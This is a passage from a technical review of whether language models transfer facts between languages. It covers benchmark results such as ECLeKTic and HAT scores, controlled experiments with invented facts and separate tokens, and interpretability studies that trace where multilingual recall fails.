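Facts in the Persian experiment were much more likely to transfer between languages if their subjects were common in English text. After the strict deletion, the transfer score was close to chance for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English training text. The score was 46% to 51% for subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times.

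This helps explain why the model did so badly on facts about Persian subjects. The median Persian subject appeared about 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for the other subjects. In English, the model got 21% of the facts about Persian subjects right, against 61% of the rest, so it had little to carry over.

However, being common in English did not fully make up for the deleted Persian text. For subjects that appeared between 1 and 10 million times, the model trained on the complete Persian text got 82% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, while the model trained after the strict deletion got 51%.

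The kind of fact also mattered. The model's accuracy at naming the country a capital belongs to was 96% with the complete Persian text and 48% after the strict deletion. For places of death, accuracy was near chance in both languages, even with the complete text. The model had apparently never learned these facts, so its failure to give them in Persian is not evidence for or against transfer.

A model can recognise well-known material even in languages with little text online. *OWL* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o on passages from 20 books, newly translated into languages such as Tahitian, Yoruba and Sesotho. GPT-4o named the book and its author for 69% of these passages, although it had probably never seen the books in these languages. When the researchers hid a character's name, it filled in the name correctly only 6% of the time. Recognising a famous book is much easier than recalling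 a name from a specific passage, and any names left in the text could help the model recognise the book.

The Persian experiment controls the second language's text more tightly than most tests do, but it covers only one language pair and one small model. Researchers outside the companies that make the largest models can't delete facts from the training text, so they need another way to test those models.

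### Facts from a single Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia to find facts that a model has probably read in only one language. For example, Tobias Meister, the voice actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, had an article in the German Wikipedia but in none of the other eleven languages in the study. If a model can name Meister when asked in Korean who usually dubs Pitt into German, it has probably drawn on what it learned from German text.

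The researchers took 100 articles from each of the 12 Wikipedias as they stood in July 2023. Each article had at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other languages. Google's Gemini wrote a question about each article. Native speakers then discarded questions about general knowledge and added context where a foreign reader would need it, changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev", for example. This left 384 questions. The researchers had each one translated into the other 11 languages and checked by hand.

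The benchmark has two scores. The transfer score is the share of correct answers in a target language, counting only questions that the model answers correctly in the source language. The overall score counts all the questions and requires a correct answer in both languages. They are related by

overall score = share right in the source language × transfer score

so any one of these numbers follows from the other two. A weak model can get a high transfer score by knowing a few facts in every language, and the overall score guards against this.

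Later tests have added newer models. Goldman and Shaham (2025) reported a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a Google Research article also called *ECLeKTic*. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, asking each question ten times. The table combines these results, with the missing number in each row calculated from the formula.

| Model | Date of test | Right in source language | Transfer score | Overall score |
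|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | February 2025 | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 68% | 77.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 56% | 67.0% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 53% | 70.0% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | June 2026 | 69% | 78.0% | 53% |

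Gemini 3 Flash had the highest transfer score of the 20 models. Its score was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's from a year earlier, but the two tests used different prompts and judge models, so small differences between the scores are not very informative. Newer models may well score higher.

Larger models mostly do better overall because they know more facts to begin with. Goldman and colleagues compared seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found that the transfer score rose steeply up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 percentage points.

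These models understood the questions well enough. When Goldman and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt in its original language, Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%. Telling the model to use what it knew in other languages raised the score only to 64.4%, while naming the source language raised it to 70.0% and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%. The title was in its original spelling, so it also restored some of the tokens that translation had removed. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also reports gains from prompts that approach a question through other languages, without changing the model's weights.

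### What the Wikipedia test cannot rule out

ECLeKTic assumes that if a fact's Wikipedia article exists in only one language, the fact is missing from training text in other languages, and outsiders can't check this. An English-language fan site might mention who dubs Brad Pitt in Germany, even if the English Wikipedia has no article about Meister. Any such text would make transfer look stronger than it is. The Persian experiment suggests this is a real concern, since deleting only the sentences that stated a fact left clues elsewhere in the text.

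The choice of facts also favours obscure subjects, which may transfer less well than famous ones. To check this, Goldman and colleagues made a second set of questions from each Wikipedia's most-viewed articles and tested them only in languages that had no article on the subject. The transfer scores hardly changed for most of the large models. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score, for example, was 67.8%.

The questions and answers have also been public since early 2025, so there is a growing risk that newer models were trained on them in all 12 languages. Bajpai and colleagues warn that such contamination could make progress look greater than it is. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026) reduces the risk by selecting facts by date and checking them against the model's existing knowledge.

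The translated questions can also share tokens with the original text. "Tobias Meister" and "Brad Pitt" are spelled the same in German and Indonesian, so a surface association between the two names could produce the right answer in both. About a fifth of the questions ask for the date of an event, and the digits of a year are usually the same in every language. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, though on at most 16 questions, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

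Written reasoning makes the newer scores harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a transfer score of 66.0% with reasoning on and 44.9% with it off. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 78.0% to 68.0% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. About 96% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question. Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions into English before answering, but even one name written in English could help it retrieve a fact.

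### Have models become better at transfer?

Bajpai and colleagues object that the transfer score partly measures how reliably a model knows a fact in the source language. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, whether the question is in German or Indonesian. Its transfer is perfect, because the language makes no difference. But after a correct answer in German, the model has only a 50% chance of answering correctly in Indonesian, so its transfer score is 50%.

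They propose a measure called the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. Let s be the share of ten attempts that a model gets right on a question in the source language, and t the average share it gets right in the target languages. The HAT score is the slope m of the line

t = m s

that best fits all the questions. A slope of 1, or 100%, means the model is right as often in the target languages as in the source language. The model in the example would score 100%.

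By the HAT score, models transfer more of what they know than the transfer score suggests, and some of the apparent progress between models disappears. Going from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters raised the transfer score of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models from 53.5% to 61.0%, but raised their HAT score only from 80.1% to 82.2%. Gemini 3 Flash's transfer score was 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its HAT score was only 2.9 points higher (84.6% compared with 81.7%).

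The HAT score can't by itself show that knowledge is shared between languages, because a model that had half-learned a fact separately in German and in Indonesian would also get a slope of 1. As with the transfer score, researchers need some assurance that the model was trained on the fact in only one language.

Whether newer models transfer facts between languages better depends on how the models are grouped. The median HAT score on ECLeKTic was 65% for models whose training data ended before January 2025 and 75% for later ones. The two groups' scores were almost the same when the researchers instead used a program to find the grouping that best fit the accuracy figures, which put some of the later models in the older group.

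The two other tests in the study, on school mathematics and academic knowledge, showed clearer progress. They also showed almost no effect of script:

| Test | HAT score, same script | HAT score, different script |
|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 79.1% | 61.7% |
| School mathematics | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Academic knowledge | 79.0% | 80.9% |

These are averages over all 20 models. If a different script generally made questions harder for models to understand, the mathematics scores should have fallen too. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because ECLeKTic requires the model to recall facts and match names across languages, while the other tests mainly require reasoning about concepts.

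Goldman and colleagues found the same effect of script in Gemini 2.0 Pro. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the study but uses the Latin script, and facts transferred between Indonesian and those languages about as well as they did among the European languages. Facts also transferred well between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters.

The direction of transfer also mattered. Facts from Hindi sources had an average transfer score of 78.6% in other languages, but facts from other languages averaged only 59.6% in Hindi. Hindi's script and tokens are the same in both directions, so token overlap alone can't explain the difference. However, the two averages cover different facts, and the Hindi questions may have been about subjects that also appear in other languages.

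## Do separate tokens alone stop facts from crossing?

In small models, separate tokens alone are enough to stop facts from crossing. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, and learning a fact from one copy gave a model no measurable help with that fact in the other. General skills cross between separate tokens more easily than facts do, and researchers disagree about whether facts begin to cross as models grow.

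Comparing real languages can't isolate the effect of separate tokens. Hindi and English differ in script, but also in grammar, in the topics people write about, and in how much good text is available. Any of these differences could explain weak transfer between them.

### Counting how often a model sees a fact

Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and prepared each in English, Arabic and Russian. For each fact in each language, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts stating or implying it, in the style of blog posts, news items or advertisements. The names appear in each language's own script, so "Arqous" shares no tokens with its Arabic form.

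They then trained bilingual models from scratch on web text, half in each language, with the invented facts mixed in. They split the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in the first language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the second.

After training, each model answered five multiple-choice questions per fact in each language, none of which appeared in the training text. One question was whether Arqous comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach. In models trained only on English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to 96% with the most exposures, so the facts were easy enough to learn.

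To compare the value of exposures in languages A and B, the researchers fitted this equation to all the facts:

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

Here acc_A is the model's accuracy on questions in language A about a fact, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of times it saw the fact in each language. The intercept α is the predicted accuracy with no exposures. β_A is the accuracy gained from each exposure in A, and β_B is the gain from each exposure in B. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio of the two gains:

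CL_eq = 100 × β_B / β_A

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is English, B is Arabic, α is 0.35, β_A is 0.0005 and β_B is 0.0001. For a fact with 200 exposures in English and 500 in Arabic, the predicted accuracy on English questions is 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.50. The score is 100 × 0.0001 / 0.0005 = 20%, so five exposures in Arabic raise the predicted accuracy as much as one in English.

If a model learned all facts twice as fast, both gains would double and the score would stay the same. Gaber and colleagues report the average of the two directions for each pair of languages.

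A model with 360 million parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens, scored 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In that model, 1,000 exposures in English raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 percentage points, while 1,000 exposures in Arabic raised it by 0.3. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 140 billion tokens, scored 5.9% for English and Arabic.

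Training on Arabic did help the smaller model with English, which it predicted slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone. But hardly any of what it gained from Arabic was knowledge of the facts.

Two common remedies made little difference. The best score was 2.2% with code-switching, which replaces some words in the training text with their translations, and 2.5% with training that made the model process matching passages in the two languages more similarly.

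### Two copies of English

Copying a language predates this study. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by shifting every character's numeric code, so that English and its copy had no characters in common. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) added 2,048 to each token's number instead. This ensures that words are split the same way in both versions, whereas a tokeniser can split text differently once its characters have changed.

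Gaber and colleagues also made a second copy of English by shifting the token numbers, and combined this with their invented facts. Because the two copies have the same grammar, culture, data quality and word frequencies, only the separate tokens can be the cause if facts fail to cross between them.

The score was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one. In these runs each copy contained different web documents, but the small model still scored −0.1% when both copies contained the same ones. All these scores, and the English–Arabic score of 0.9%, are effectively zero. The estimates are noisy (the 95% confidence interval for the English–Arabic score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%), so the negative scores don't mean that an exposure in one copy did harm in the other.

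The names may make the test unfair. "Arqous" has different token numbers in each copy, so a model that has seen it only in the first has little basis for recognising it in the second. Gaber and colleagues partly address this with another set of facts, about invented people with common first and last names. Ordinary text in both copies contains those names many times, yet the score was −8.3%, which gives no sign of transfer. Estimates from this set are even noisier, because accuracy was already 60% with no exposures.

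The model had nevertheless learned much the same thing from both copies. Gaber and colleagues compared the vectors of matching tokens, such as "dog" in one copy and "dog" in the other. Their average similarity was 0.012, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random pairing and 1 means that the vectors point the same way. But in both copies, the vectors were arranged in a similar way relative to one another. When the researchers fitted a single linear transformation from one copy to the other on 80% of the tokens and applied it to the remaining 20%, the similarity of matching tokens rose to 0.560.

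This weakens the argument that poor transfer indicates surface association. The model had learned a good deal about how English words relate to one another, once in each copy, but facts still didn't cross between the copies. Failure to cross therefore shows that the model had no single record of the fact that it could use from both copies, but doesn't by itself show that the model learned only word matching. The vector comparison covers only ordinary vocabulary, so it doesn't show how the model stored the facts.

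### How much sharing is enough?

Gaber and colleagues then restored parts of the connection between the two copies of English. The table gives the scores for the 360-million-parameter model.

| Connection between the copies | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| Matching tokens share 20% of their vectors | 8.6% |
| Matching tokens share 50% of their vectors | 82.7% |
| Matching tokens share 90% of their vectors | 95.8% |
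| Matching tokens start with identical vectors | 78.6% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens are the same in both | 59.9% |
| Code-switching in 60% of documents | 71.8% |

In the second to fourth rows, the researchers tied part of each vector to the matching token's vector, so training always changed those parts together. Most of the improvement came between 20% and 50%.

Identical starting vectors also worked fairly well, although nothing held the vectors together afterwards. Training did drive matching tokens apart, as Gaber and colleagues say, but by less than their wording suggests, since the vectors still had a similarity of 0.939 at the end. More strikingly, this small separation went with a loss of about a fifth of an exposure's value.

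Sharing a few tokens completely worked better than sharing a small part of every token, as long as the shared tokens were common. The 2% most frequent tokens make up half of all running text. In two runs that each shared 8% of the vocabulary, the score was 66.9% when the shared tokens made up 69% of the text, and 51.7% when they made up 47%.

Code-switching and shared tokens helped much less between English and Arabic. Code-switching reached only 2.2%, compared with 71.8% between the copies. The researchers also replaced Arabic tokens with English ones wherever a single token translated into a single token, using the same set of English tokens that had produced the score of 51.7%, but the English–Arabic score was only 1.6%. The shared tokens covered less of the Arabic text (35%), but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Separate tokens are enough to stop facts from crossing,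 but other differences between real languages evidently matter too.

### Shared tokens and shared meanings

The most effective remedy for real languages was to rewrite one language entirely in English tokens. Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary of 11 million entries to replace each Arabic word with an English one, and kept the Arabic word order. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". If two Arabic words have the same English translation, one gets a number, as in "dog1", so that a program can turn the text back into Arabic. Words missing from the dictionary are spelled in Latin letters.

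This raised the score for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6%, and for English and Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model, the score rose from 5.9% to 12.5%. The confidence intervals for all three increases exclude zero.

The researchers then checked whether sharing tokens would help if the tokens did not share meanings.

| Second language | Tokens shared with English | Shared tokens have the same meaning | CL_eq |
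|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic in its own script | No | | 0.9% |
| Arabic translated word by word | Yes | Yes | 12.6% |
| Arabic translated with a shuffled dictionary | Yes | No | 3.0% |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | Yes | No | −0.3% |
| English with shuffled token numbers | Yes | No | −2.6% |

In the last row, both copies of English use the same token numbers, but the number for "dog" in one might stand for "seven" in the other. Facts crossed between them no better than between copies that share no tokens. For Russian, shuffling the dictionary reduced the score from 23.3% to 3.6%.

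Kallini and colleagues also found that shared meanings matter, though in their experiments tokens with less similar meanings still helped. They trained small bilingual models, taught them in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested them in the second language. For English and Arabic, they ranked the tokens the languages have in common by how similarly each language uses them. Models got 61.1% right in Arabic when the two languages shared only the top half of these tokens, and 49.4% when they shared only the bottom half. With no shared tokens, models got 32.9% right, close to the one third expected from guessing.

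The two findings may be compatible. The bottom half of a ranking can still contain many tokens with related uses, whereas a shuffled dictionary leaves almost no correspondence. Also, one study measured a skill and the other measured facts.

Word-by-word translation is a flawed test of whether a model has grasped a meaning, because it restores the token overlap that the change of language removed. An Arabic text about Arqous now contains the English word "celery", so a surface association between the name and that word could produce the right answer in English. The shuffled dictionary doesn't rule this out, because it replaces the Arabic for celery with an unrelated English word, which breaks the association along with the meaning. The experiment is good evidence that facts cross between languages when the texts share tokens, but the model may not have stored those facts as concepts.

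The 12.6% score is surprisingly low given how much overlap the translation restores. Gaber and colleagues suggest that imperfections in the translation, such as the added numbers and the words spelled out in Latin letters, may partly explain it. Those words probably include invented names, whose spelling may not match the English one. The remaining differences in grammar and word order could also lower the score.

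### Skills that cross without shared tokens

Several earlier studies concluded that shared tokens hardly matter. K and colleagues studied BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained some on English and a second language, and others on Fake-English and the same second language. They then taught each model the sentence-judging task in its version of English and tested it in the second language.

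| Test language | Trained with English | Trained with Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Removing every shared word piece lowered performance by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scrambling the word order during training lowered it much more, so the models seem to have relied on similarities in structure.

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a model of this type on English alone. They froze its layers and trained only a new set of token vectors on text in another language. After teaching the model the sentence-judging task with its English vectors, they swapped in the new ones. The best version averaged 70.0% across 15 languages, compared with 70.4% for models trained on both languages together with a shared vocabulary and 71.1% for those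 with separate ones. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a model trained on one language learns some abstractions that work in others. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reports that common representations emerge without any shared vocabulary, and that sharing the model's layers matters most.

Gaber and colleagues accept that similar structure arises without shared tokens, but argue that knowledge of facts does not come with it. Some of the best support for this distinction comes from *PreAlign* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tests both a skill and facts on the same kind of model. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens of a copy of English with separate tokens. The model learned the sentence-judging task in English and scored 79.8% on it in English and 74.9% in the copy. For invented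 facts it had seen only in English, it picked the right statement in the copy 26.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

Li and colleagues also found that the timing of alignment matters. When they first trained the model to give matching words similar representations, and reinforced this with some code-switching, its score on the facts rose to 90.3%. When they aligned the representations only after the main training, the score was 28.4%. A model may therefore need these similar representations while it is learning a fact.

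Late alignment doesn't reliably improve skills either. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained an existing multilingual model to represent pairs of languages more similarly. They then trained it in English to label parts of speech and classify sentences. Its accuracy in other languages rose or fell depending on the training method, and the similarity of its representations did not reliably predict the direction of the change.

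Skills do not always transfer without shared tokens. In experiments by Kallini and colleagues, the score for Spanish on the sentence-judging task fell from 74.6% to 42.7% when English and Spanish had no tokens in common. Their models predict the next token, as today's chatbots do, which might explain why their results differ from BERT's. But Li and colleagues' model also predicts the next token, and the same skill transferred to a copy with separate tokens.

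The balance between the languages is another possible explanation. Kallini and colleagues used similar amounts of text in each, while Li and colleagues used a hundred times more English. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of balance using two copies of English. With an equal split, the model predicted each copy worse than a model trained on that copy's half alone. With a 90/10 split, it predicted the rarer copy about as well as a model trained on twice as much of that copy. The average similarity between the vectors of matching tokens was 0.02 with the equal split and 0.28 with the 90/10 split.

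Gaber and colleagues used an equal split throughout, which may have made transfer between their copies of English unusually hard. But an unequal split doesn't seem to be enough for facts to transfer, since Li and colleagues' model scored close to chance on them. Schäfer and colleagues also found that an unequal split helped much less with French and English than with two copies of English.

Even a grammar rule may fail to transfer between texts that use separate tokens. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb has to agree with "dogs", although "donkey" is closer. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on English text with many sentences that reveal this rule, and then on English text with such sentences removed. The revealing sentences in the first stage raised accuracy in the second by 5.5 percentage points when both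 stages used the same tokens, but by only 0.8 points when they used separate ones. Sharing just 1,000 tokens brought the gain back to 5.8 points. Even the best score was only about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also froze the models' layers during the second stage, so this is not quite how a multilingual model would normally learn.

### Does the gap close as models grow?

Li and colleagues trained models on English and four other languages together, stated invented facts in English, and asked for them in the other languages. Facts crossed from English to the other languages better in larger models. Guessing would again be right 25% of the time.

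| Test language | 150 million parameters | 400 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.2% | 37.8% | 49.6% |
| Russian | 26.3% | 37.7% | 48.0% |
| Arabic | 26.8% | 36.1% | 45.5% |
| German | 25.1% | 39.5% | 44.1% |

Gaber and colleagues dispute the conclusion that scale solves the problem. They argue that a larger model learns every fact better, so its accuracy in a second language can rise even if the relative value of seeing a fact in another language stays the same. By their measure, which corrects for this, most of that value was still missing at 7 billion parameters, and copies of English showed no improvement.

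This reply is only partly convincing. If no facts crossed from English, a model would score about 25% in Chinese however well it had learned them, so a score of 49.6% means that some did. Correcting for better learning could make the improvement look smaller but not remove it. Some of the improvement might come from tokens that the real languages share with English, and Li and colleagues did not repeat their test on copies of English with larger models.

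Gaber and colleagues' evidence on scale is also weaker than it looks. They describe the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% for English and Arabic as a partial improvement, but warn against interpreting differences of a few percentage points. Each score comes from a single training run, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of facts, not for variation between runs.

The shape of the fitted equation matters here as well. A straight line assumes that the thousandth exposure adds as much as the first, whereas accuracy actually rises quickly at first and then levels off. The researchers tried a second equation that allows for this:

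acc_A = a log(N_A + c N_B + 1) + b

Here c is the number of exposures in A that one exposure in B is worth, and a and b set the height and position of the curve. This equation fitted the results better but gave very different scores:

| Setting | CL_eq, straight line | CL_eq, curve |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 0.09% |
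| Arabic translated word by word, 360 million parameters | 12.6% | 0.49% |
| Copies of English with identical starting vectors | 78.6% | 45.1% |

Under the curved fit, the larger English–Arabic model did no better than the smaller one, and 1,000 exposures in word-by-word Arabic were equivalent to only about five in English. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because a, b and c can offset one another in the curve, which makes c hard to estimate. Both equations rank the main conditions in nearly the same order, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

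We can't infer much about the largest models from either equation. Some facts crossed between scripts in the Wikipedia tests and the Persian experiment, so separate tokens don't always prevent transfer. The Persian model was small too, but it had trained on far more text than Gaber and colleagues' small models.

Commercial models differ from these experimental ones in several ways that could help facts cross. They train on much more text and many more languages, go through further training, and can often reason in English before they answer. They also see translations of the same documents, which Gaber and colleagues kept out of their English–Arabic training text. Translations in separate documents may not be enough, since giving both copies of English the same documents didn't help. Documents that mix languages might help more, as code-switching did for the copies.

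The facts were also very simple, each linking a name to one attribute. Training data about a real person or company contains many connected facts, some in both languages, and these could help a model learn that two names refer to the same thing.

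## When a fact fails in another language, is it absent or unreached?

Often the model has the fact, but the question fails to retrieve it. Researchers have recovered many missing answers by adjusting a model's internal state, supplying a name in its original spelling, or asking the same question several times. These methods don't give the model the answer, so it must already have had the fact. In other cases, no trace of the right answer appears. But most of this evidence concerns facts that a model learned in its original training and may have read in several languages.

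### What languages share inside a model

A fact learned in English can help with a Chinese question only if the model processes the two languages partly in the same way. *Separating Tongue from Thought* tests this by activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The main experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, went as follows:

1. Ask the model to translate "book" from German to Italian, and save its internal state at the last token of the prompt after each layer.
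2. Ask it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese.
3. At one layer of this second run, replace the state at the last token with the saved state from the same layer of the first run.
4. Let the second run finish, and see which word the model now rates most probable.
5. Repeat this for every layer.

| Layer where the researchers swapped the state | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
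| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The middle row shows that by layer 12, the state at the end of the prompt already determines the output language but doesn't yet contain the word to translate. The language and the concept therefore reach this position at different layers.

The researchers then swapped the states at the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt. When they replaced the state for the French "citron" with the one for the German "Buch", the model wrote the Chinese word for "book", so the swap had changed the concept but not the output language.

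This could still mean that the model has a separate German concept of a book and a separate route from German to Chinese. To test this, the researchers averaged the states for the same word in five languages. If the concept and the language are separate parts of the state, then

state(book, German) = book + German

and the average over five languages is

book + (German + Dutch + Chinese + Spanish + Russian) / 5

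Averaging a concept across five languages slightly improved translation in Llama 2 7B and several other models, so the concept survives the averaging intact. If each language had its own concept of a book, the average would mix five different concepts, and translation should get worse.

One of the five languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may have helped the model. A second experiment avoids this problem by averaging states from prompts in languages other than English and having the model write an English definition from the average. These definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the English word.

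Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a 2025 article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness. The parts of the mechanism that the languages seemed to share contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three languages. Only 10 of those 20 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

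The researchers then changed one part of the mechanism at a time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French or Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. They could also change only the output language. The synonym swap took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, so these features may be only part of the mechanism.

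The researchers nevertheless describe English as the default output. The shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English word "large" than on its counterparts in other languages, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

Larger models seem to share more between languages. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between a text and its translation than a smaller model did, especially for English and Chinese. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reported a similar pattern in 2023. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential English training passages had almost no estimated influence on the same queries in Korean and Turkish. Their influence grew steadily across models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters. This second result is thin evidence, since it comes from two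 queries.

Text length may also matter. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary finding that the last sentences of an English paragraph and its French translation share more features than the first sentences do. They suggest that the model builds a fuller understanding as it reads. If they are right, a one-line factual question may give a model little chance to form the shared representation.

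Translating "book" is much easier than recalling a fact about a person. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used patching to copy the state at the last token of an English sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", into a sentence in another language. The results suggest that this state works like an instruction, such as "give the country, in English", which the model applies to whatever subject the sentence contains. An instruction formed in English also worked on a subject written in another language, so the model must represent subjects in much the same way in both, though the step that produces the answer depends on the language.

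Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models got right, so their results show how recall can work across languages but can't explain why it fails.

### Following a question through the layers

Researchers often use the logit lens to find out where recall fails. It treats the state after a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into probabilities for the next token. These roughly show what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

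Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B for the capital of Canada in Chinese. In the middle layers, the most probable token was the English "Ottawa". In the last few layers, the model switched to Chinese and answered "Toronto".

Wang and colleagues built a test set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages and compared a model's internal states for pairs of questions in different languages. Some pairs asked for the same fact, some for the capitals of different countries, and some for unrelated facts. In Llama 2, the states for unrelated questions began to differ around layer 9, and those for different capitals around layer 12. Questions about the same fact had similar states until layer 28, where the states separated by language. The researchers conclude that the model first identifies the type of fact requested, then retrieves the answer in a form largely independent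 of language, and finally converts it into the right language.

Some of the similarity in the early layers is trivial, because every prompt ended in "The answer is:" or a translation of it, and in most languages the colon was the same token. The similarity in the middle layers is more meaningful, because it depended on which fact the prompt was about.

In a mainly English model, the shared form may be closest to English without consisting of English words. The logit lens decoded mostly English words from the middle layers of Llama 2, but it decoded English, French, Spanish and German words from those of BLOOM, which trained on a more even mix of languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared representations, with a small set of features in the last layers determining the output language.

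To repair the last step, Wang and colleagues bypassed the final layers with a simple linear formula:

f(h) = W h + b

Here h is the state shortly before the last layer, and f(h) approximates the state after it. They fitted W and b separately for each language, using questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in a small BLOOM model. Accuracy was much lower, at 53.9% and 28.0%, when Google Translate translated the questions into English and the answers back into the original language.

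The shortcut corrected a net of about 15% of each model's errors. Some errors therefore arise in the last step, but this repair leaves most of the wrong answers unexplained.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted both kinds of failure in Llama 3.2 3B. They asked the model in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish for facts such as Thailand's main religion, and it got 21.3% right. In 21.7% of the wrong cases, the right English answer was the most probable token around layer 21, but the model then failed to produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right answer was never the most probable token in English either.

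These proportions seem to conflict with the account by Wang and colleagues, who trace most inconsistencies to the last step, but the two studies selected different errors. Wang and colleagues looked at questions the model answered correctly in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including answers to questions the model may not have been able to answer in any language.

Lu and colleagues tried to repair both kinds of failure. For the first, they noticed that the model translated the answer words correctly 56.1% of the time when asked to do only that. They averaged its internal states over many translation prompts, did the same for factual questions, and took the difference:

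Δ = average state when translating − average state when recalling facts

When Δ was added to the model's state at layer 21 as it answered each factual question, the share of correct answers in the target language rose from 39.6% to 67.7% among questions for which the right English answer had formed.

For the second kind, they averaged the model's states over prompts that began with five solved examples, and added the average at an early layer. The model then formed the right answer in its middle layers more often. The two repairs together raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

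The vectors were the same for every question and every language, so they can't have supplied the individual answers. At least some of the 78.3% were therefore facts that the model had stored but failed to retrieve. Jang, Kim and Lee reasoned similarly about the general shift in their English experiments. The model still got many questions wrong after both repairs, and we can't tell from this experiment whether those facts were missing or just harder to reach. The study also covers only one small model.

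A related experiment supports the idea that the middle layers matter. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Copying the middle-layer state from the English run into the failed run often corrected the answer. Because that state might only have supplied the letter of the right option, they also tried states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter, which worked less well. However, the questions tested reading comprehension and common sense, not recall of facts.

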